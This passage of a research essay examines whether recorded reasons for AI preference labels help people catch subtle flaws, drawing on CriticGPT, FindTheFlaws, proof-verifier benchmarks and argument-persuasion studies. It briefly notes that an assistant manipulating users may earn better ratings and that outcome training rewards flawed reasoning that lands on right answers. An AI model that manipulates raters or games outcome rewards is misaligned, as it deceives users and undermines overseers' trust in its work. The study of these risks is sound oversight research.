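The 44.4% figure comes from 90 solutions with right answers in which a 7-billion-parameter grader had flagged a step. The researchers examined the first flagged step in each and found a real error in 40. They had also chosen problem sets on which step grading and answer grading disagreed most. The figure therefore shows how often the grader's flags were justified, and the share of all right-answer solutions that contain an error could be far lower.

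Some of these errors were also minor. A later step corrected the error in 8 of the 40 cases, while the other 32 solutions left it uncorrected. One problem asked for the slope of the line through the two points where two circles meet. The solution wrongly rejected the origin as one of those points but still reached the right answer.

Even if invalid reasoning rarely reaches the right answer, it can still produce a large share of the right answers. Suppose that valid solutions always reach the right answer and invalid ones do so 10% of the time. If 600 of a model's 1,000 attempts at easy problems are valid, the other 400 produce 40 right answers, so 40 of 640 right answers (6%) come from invalid reasoning. If only 100 of its 1,000 attempts at hard problems are valid, the other 900 produce 90 right answers, so 90 of 190 (47%) come from invalid reasoning. The share is larger on hard problems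 because more of the attempts are invalid.

This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that flawed solutions were most common on problems the model seldom solved. The easy case is also compatible with the 44.4% figure. If a grader flags 32 of the 40 flawed solutions and wrongly flags 40 of the 600 valid ones, 32 of its 72 flags (44.4%) are justified, although only 6% of the solutions with correct answers are flawed.

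The remaining differences probably come partly from the graders. Ding and colleagues found that many models flag trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction. Qwen3-32B may do this less than smaller models, but the 20% to 40% range still depends on its grading.

### When an answer reveals its route

The same arithmetic shows when to trust a right answer. Let q be the share of attempts with invalid reasoning and g the chance that invalid reasoning still gives the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the flawed share of right answers is:

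qg / (1 − q + qg)

A right answer is good evidence of valid reasoning when the solver usually reasons well on problems of that difficulty and wrong methods rarely reach the right answer. Training on answers can make wrong methods succeed more often over time, because it rewards the ones that reach the right answer.

Computer-checked proofs largely avoid the problem, since the checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Gupta and Joshi note that the formal statement may still not express the problem people meant to solve.

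For a choice between two responses, g is at least 50% even for a pure guess, which changes the flawed share considerably:

| Share of attempts with bad reasoning | Bad reasoning succeeds 10% of the time | Bad reasoning succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% of right answers are flawed | 25% are flawed |
| 90% | 47% are flawed | 82% are flawed |

A cue such as length, which is right more often than a guess, raises these shares further. Uesato and colleagues add that in other fields, bad behaviour can help produce a good outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may receive better ratings from them. The researchers expect outcome supervision to encourage sound reasoning less in such fields than in mathematics.

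We therefore can't infer much from rates in mathematics about how many preference labels are right for the wrong reasons. The proof verifier is more like a preference labeler than the solvers are, because it also has few verdicts to choose from and can support a correct one with an invented reason. Its training shows that grading the reason separately can help if someone can tell a real flaw from an invented one. For a preference label, that is feasible when the choice depends on a checkable fact, such as the boiling point of water on Everest, but much harder when it depends on tone or on how to weigh several small faults.

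## Whether recorded reasons help people catch subtle failures

A subtle failure is a flaw that a competent rater usually misses on a normal reading. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), who trained an AI critic at OpenAI to find such mistakes, give an example in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. ChatGPT was asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. That looks sensible, but the function would also open files in "/safedir2", because their paths start the same way. A rater could easily miss this flaw and still be right to prefer the answer to a worse one.

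Asking raters for reasons could help people catch flaws like this in three ways. Having to explain a choice might make the rater look more carefully. The explanation might also give a second person a specific claim to check. When two raters choose the same response for different reasons, comparing the reasons might reveal a problem that only one of them noticed.

### How often experts name the flaw

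*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected long answers to difficult questions in fields such as medicine, science and programming. Experts either confirmed that an answer was correct or described what was wrong with it. The team then measured how often a single expert could recognise a flawed answer and name the flaw. They used a language model to compare descriptions of the flaw.

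GPT-4 mostly got the medical questions wrong. Clinicians could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. A single clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but recognised only 44% of the flawed ones. Where naming the recorded error was also graded, a single clinician named it in 34% of the flawed answers.

The programming results are closer to the case of labels that are right for the wrong reasons. Experts read written arguments about whether a program worked. An expert identified the recorded flaw 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong conclusion, but only 26% of the time when the conclusion was right and the reasoning was faulty. So a reviewer may well miss flaws in the rationale for a correct label.

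The 26% figure measures how often one expert's description matched another's, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the task may be ambiguous. An argument can have several flaws, so an expert who didn't name the recorded flaw may have found a different one.

Experts did far better at judging the programs themselves, with 98% accuracy. To reject a program, they had to supply an input on which it failed. Such an input is also a kind of recorded reason, but anybody can check it by running the program. For the file function, "it opens /safedir2/notes.txt" would be much more useful than "the security check is weak".

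### Looking harder

*FindTheFlaws* includes an accidental test of whether greater suspicion helps. After 149 of the 319 medical questions, the team told the clinicians that the AI model had answered only 20% of the set correctly. One clinician, who reviewed every question, then agreed with the official answer 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians' combined rate barely changed (from 53.7% to 54.1%). The team did not assign the warning at random, so the first clinician's improvement could have another cause.

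Telling AI reviewers to check carefully can help them find errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on manuscripts with 145 known errors. Telling the models to verify what they read raised the detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. Rereading also helps, though *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports diminishing returns from repeated readings of the same code.

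More effort won't help raters catch failures that they lack the knowledge to recognize. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each review. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than the AI critics did. The team attributes this to short reviews, unfamiliarity with some software libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs. Asking for a reason might lengthen a short review, but it won't teach the rater how an unfamiliar library works.

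The earlier Mechanical Turk experiment found that asking workers for supporting excerpts made their ratings more accurate, but it did not test whether this helps them catch flaws that competent workers usually miss.

### Giving a second person something to check

Most of the evidence on written criticism concerns critiques by AI models. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had made deliberately hard to spot. One group worked alone, while another saw up to eight critiques written by a language model. The writers of the misleading summaries then judged the results:

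| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

People reported more faults when they had the critiques, and about the same share of those faults were valid. The figures imply that false reports rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. The critiques did not noticeably slow people down, apart from the time spent writing up the extra faults.

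McAleese and colleagues extended this approach to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and explained each one, so the team knew which flaw a critique should find. In a separate test on bugs that raters had already caught in ordinary use, reviewers who had CriticGPT's help wrote more complete critiques than unaided reviewers. They also made more false or trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did alone. OpenAI said in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to add such critics to its labelling process.

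The team also re-examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT criticised one of these answers, a contractor reviewed it with the critique and, in 24% of cases, reported a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed a "flawless" answer without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. This gap overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticisms.

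The explanations of the inserted bugs are the closest thing in this work to reasons recorded by people. Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug. They also tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, which is a good reason to have someone else check them.

The benefits were less clear when people had to choose between two responses, as preference raters do. In an early experiment, Saunders and colleagues compared individual choices with the combined judgment of five unaided people. Critiques written by people significantly improved the choices, but any improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be due to chance. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair without running them. AI critiques made no significant difference, probably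 because the AI critics could not find the bugs in such difficult programs.

### Verifiers that have to find the error

Some newer tests give an AI verifier credit only if it finds the known error. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts annotate 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. They scored verifiers first on their verdicts alone, then on whether the explanation also matched the experts' analysis. Some of the results were:

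| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but about a quarter of those rejections (18.2 points) came with a wrong or inadequate reason. Claude Opus 4.8 gave such reasons for only about 8% of its correct rejections, but it missed most of the flawed proofs. Across all eleven verifiers, requiring a sound reason lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 points, though newer models may do better.

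GPT-5.5 also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs. Kong and colleagues examined 95 of these false alarms and attributed 94 to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. A verifier that rejects almost every proof will reject many flawed ones, so the share of flawed proofs it rejects is a poor measure of its skill unless someone also checks its reasons and counts its false alarms.

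A verifier can pick the right lemma for the wrong reason, so locating an error is weaker evidence than explaining it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) includes one test of locating errors and one of explaining them. The first used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, and gave verifiers credit for locating it. Even after eight attempts, verifiers missed about 40% of the known errors. They also flagged several other passages per paper, some of which may have contained real errors that the authors had not mentioned.

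The second test required a correct description of each error and used 16 proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. When GPT-5.5 read each proof as a whole, it found 54% of them, and 76% of the errors it reported were real. Barkallah and colleagues also had it rewrite each proof as a set of short arguments, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and check each argument separately. It then found 66% of the errors, and 77% of those it reported were real. The increase from 54% to 66% amounts to only about three of the 24 errors.

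Both of these studies tested AI verifiers working alone, so they do not show whether people would benefit in the same way.

False alarm rates vary greatly between systems. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI reviewers of scientific papers, found that one system invented about 3.6% of the flaws it reported and another invented about 16.2%. All the invented flaws were minor.

### Disagreement behind matching labels

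Detailed reasons can reveal disagreements between reviewers. In one part of *FindTheFlaws*, two medical reviewers separately checked every sentence of AI-written arguments about surgery for errors. At least one of them objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598 of these (56%). A single verdict on each argument would have hidden many of these disagreements.

Recorded reasons can expose disagreement between reviewers, as the LiveNLI study showed for ordinary sentences, but that does not mean following up on the disagreements catches more flaws. When one reviewer reports a subtle error and the other sees nothing wrong, either may be right.

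Comparing reasons cannot help when everyone misses the same flaw. If two raters see the check for "/safedir" and neither thinks of "/safedir2", both may write that the function restricts access correctly. Their reasons match because both raters have the same gap in knowledge, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The medical questions suggest that such shared mistakes are common. On 97 of the 319 questions (30%), neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. The first clinician missed it 48% of the time and the others about 46%. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed it on about 22% of questions. Hard questions probably account for some of the difference. Some official answers may also have been wrong, or have reflected American medical practice, which most of the clinicians had not trained in.

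### When a reason misleads

A written reason can also make a wrong answer look better. For *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings of possible answers to common-sense questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer, and people rated the answer after reading one or both. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The official answer was the bedroom, but GPT-4o's argument against it was that a bedroom is a communal space in many households.

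The average ratings changed as follows:

| Argument shown | Social questions: right answer | Social questions: wrong answer | General questions: right answer | General questions: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered the ratings of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can make people doubt it. Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. On the social questions, the gap fell from 1.77 points with no argument to 1.03 with a supporting argument and 0.97 with arguments for and against.

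The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and the overall change from supporting arguments on the social questions could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The questions were also about plausibility, so there was no decisive fact to look up. Arguments probably have less influence on people who can check the answer, for example by running a program or looking up a boiling point.

A fluent rationale can make reviewers less careful because checking it is easier than looking for flaws. Without one, a reviewer of the file function has to work out what could go wrong. If the rationale reads "this answer checks that the file is in the safe folder", the reviewer may only look for the check, find it and move on, missing the flaw in that same line. A rationale that supports a correct label may be especially risky, because a reviewer who agrees with the label has little reason to question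 the argument.

People do not accept every criticism they read, and the contractors who worked with CriticGPT often deleted its comments. But those contractors were told to write an accurate critique, and a reviewer who is only confirming labels might be less demanding. Reviewers could reduce this risk by judging the pair themselves before they read the rationale.

### The nearest evidence to a direct test

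None of these studies collected preference labels with and without rationales and compared how well each set dealt with planted subtle flaws. The early experiment by Saunders and colleagues comes closest, because critiques written by people improved other people's choices between two responses. But it tested the effect of reading criticism, not of having to write a reason.

Researchers could test whether recorded reasons help people catch subtle flaws by adapting the design in *Tampered ML* (2026). In that design, reviewers see two plans for a machine learning experiment, one from a published paper and one with a subtle flaw added. They choose the sounder plan, then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was real and important. Researchers could randomly assign some reviewers to explain their choice before they learn what the flaw was. They would also need pairs with no planted flaw,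 to count how often asking for a reason leads people to invent a problem.

Even that experiment would not show whether the resulting labels produce better AI models. McAleese and colleagues considered training separate models on labels collected with and without critiques, but found it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but acknowledged that critics could introduce new and consistent biases into the labels.

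### What recording reasons costs

Checking a reason can take much longer than writing one. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, and that each pair's reasons take one minute to write and ten minutes to check:

| Approach | Writing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Record and check reasons for every pair | 167 hours | 1,667 hours |
| Record reasons for every pair, check a random 14% | 167 hours | 233 hours |
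| Record and check reasons for a random 14% only | 23 hours | 233 hours |
| Record and check reasons only for disputed pairs (20%) | 33 hours | 333 hours |

The times and the share of disputed pairs are invented, but reviewing 14% of tasks is realistic. McAleese and colleagues had contractors explain their ratings of critiques, and a more experienced person reviewed a random selection of each contractor's tasks. The median share reviewed was 14%.

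With these figures, recording every reason and checking some of them takes only 144 hours more than recording reasons for the sample alone. It also lets the developer look up the rater's reason if a label later looks suspicious. Asking the rater at that point would be less reliable, since people readily invent justifications for choices they didn't make. If writing a reason makes raters more careful, recording one for every pair also extends that benefit to the whole dataset.

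Checking only the pairs that raters disagree on works better for obvious flaws than for subtle ones. Suppose two raters each miss a certain flaw 80% of the time, and anyone who misses it picks the flawed response. If their misses are independent, both pick the flawed response in 64% of such pairs, both pick the better one in 4%, and they disagree in the remaining 32%, so the checker would see about a third of these pairs. If the raters always miss the flaw in the same pairs, they never disagree, and the checker would see none. A random 14% sample of all pairs would include about 14% of the flawed pairs in both cases.

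An AI critic can help choose what to check. In *ACT as Human* (2025), people could check only some of the AI-generated labels. On one set of about 50,000 images, they checked 4,866 labels that were already correct when the labels were chosen at random, compared with 2,805 when GPT-4o chose them. But the critic may miss the same errors as the raters, so a developer would still need to check some labels at random to find out what it misses.

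False alarms can quickly cancel out the work a detector saves. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested AI detectors of false claims in reviews of scientific papers. A specially trained detector found all 20 known false claims but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound material. Claude Opus 4.7 found 85% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the sound material. If 100 of 10,000 rationales contained a false claim and the same rates applied, the trained detector would send people about 2,290 to check, of which 100 (4%) would contain a false claim. Claude Opus 4.7 would send about 115, of which 85 (74%) would contain one, and would miss the other 15.
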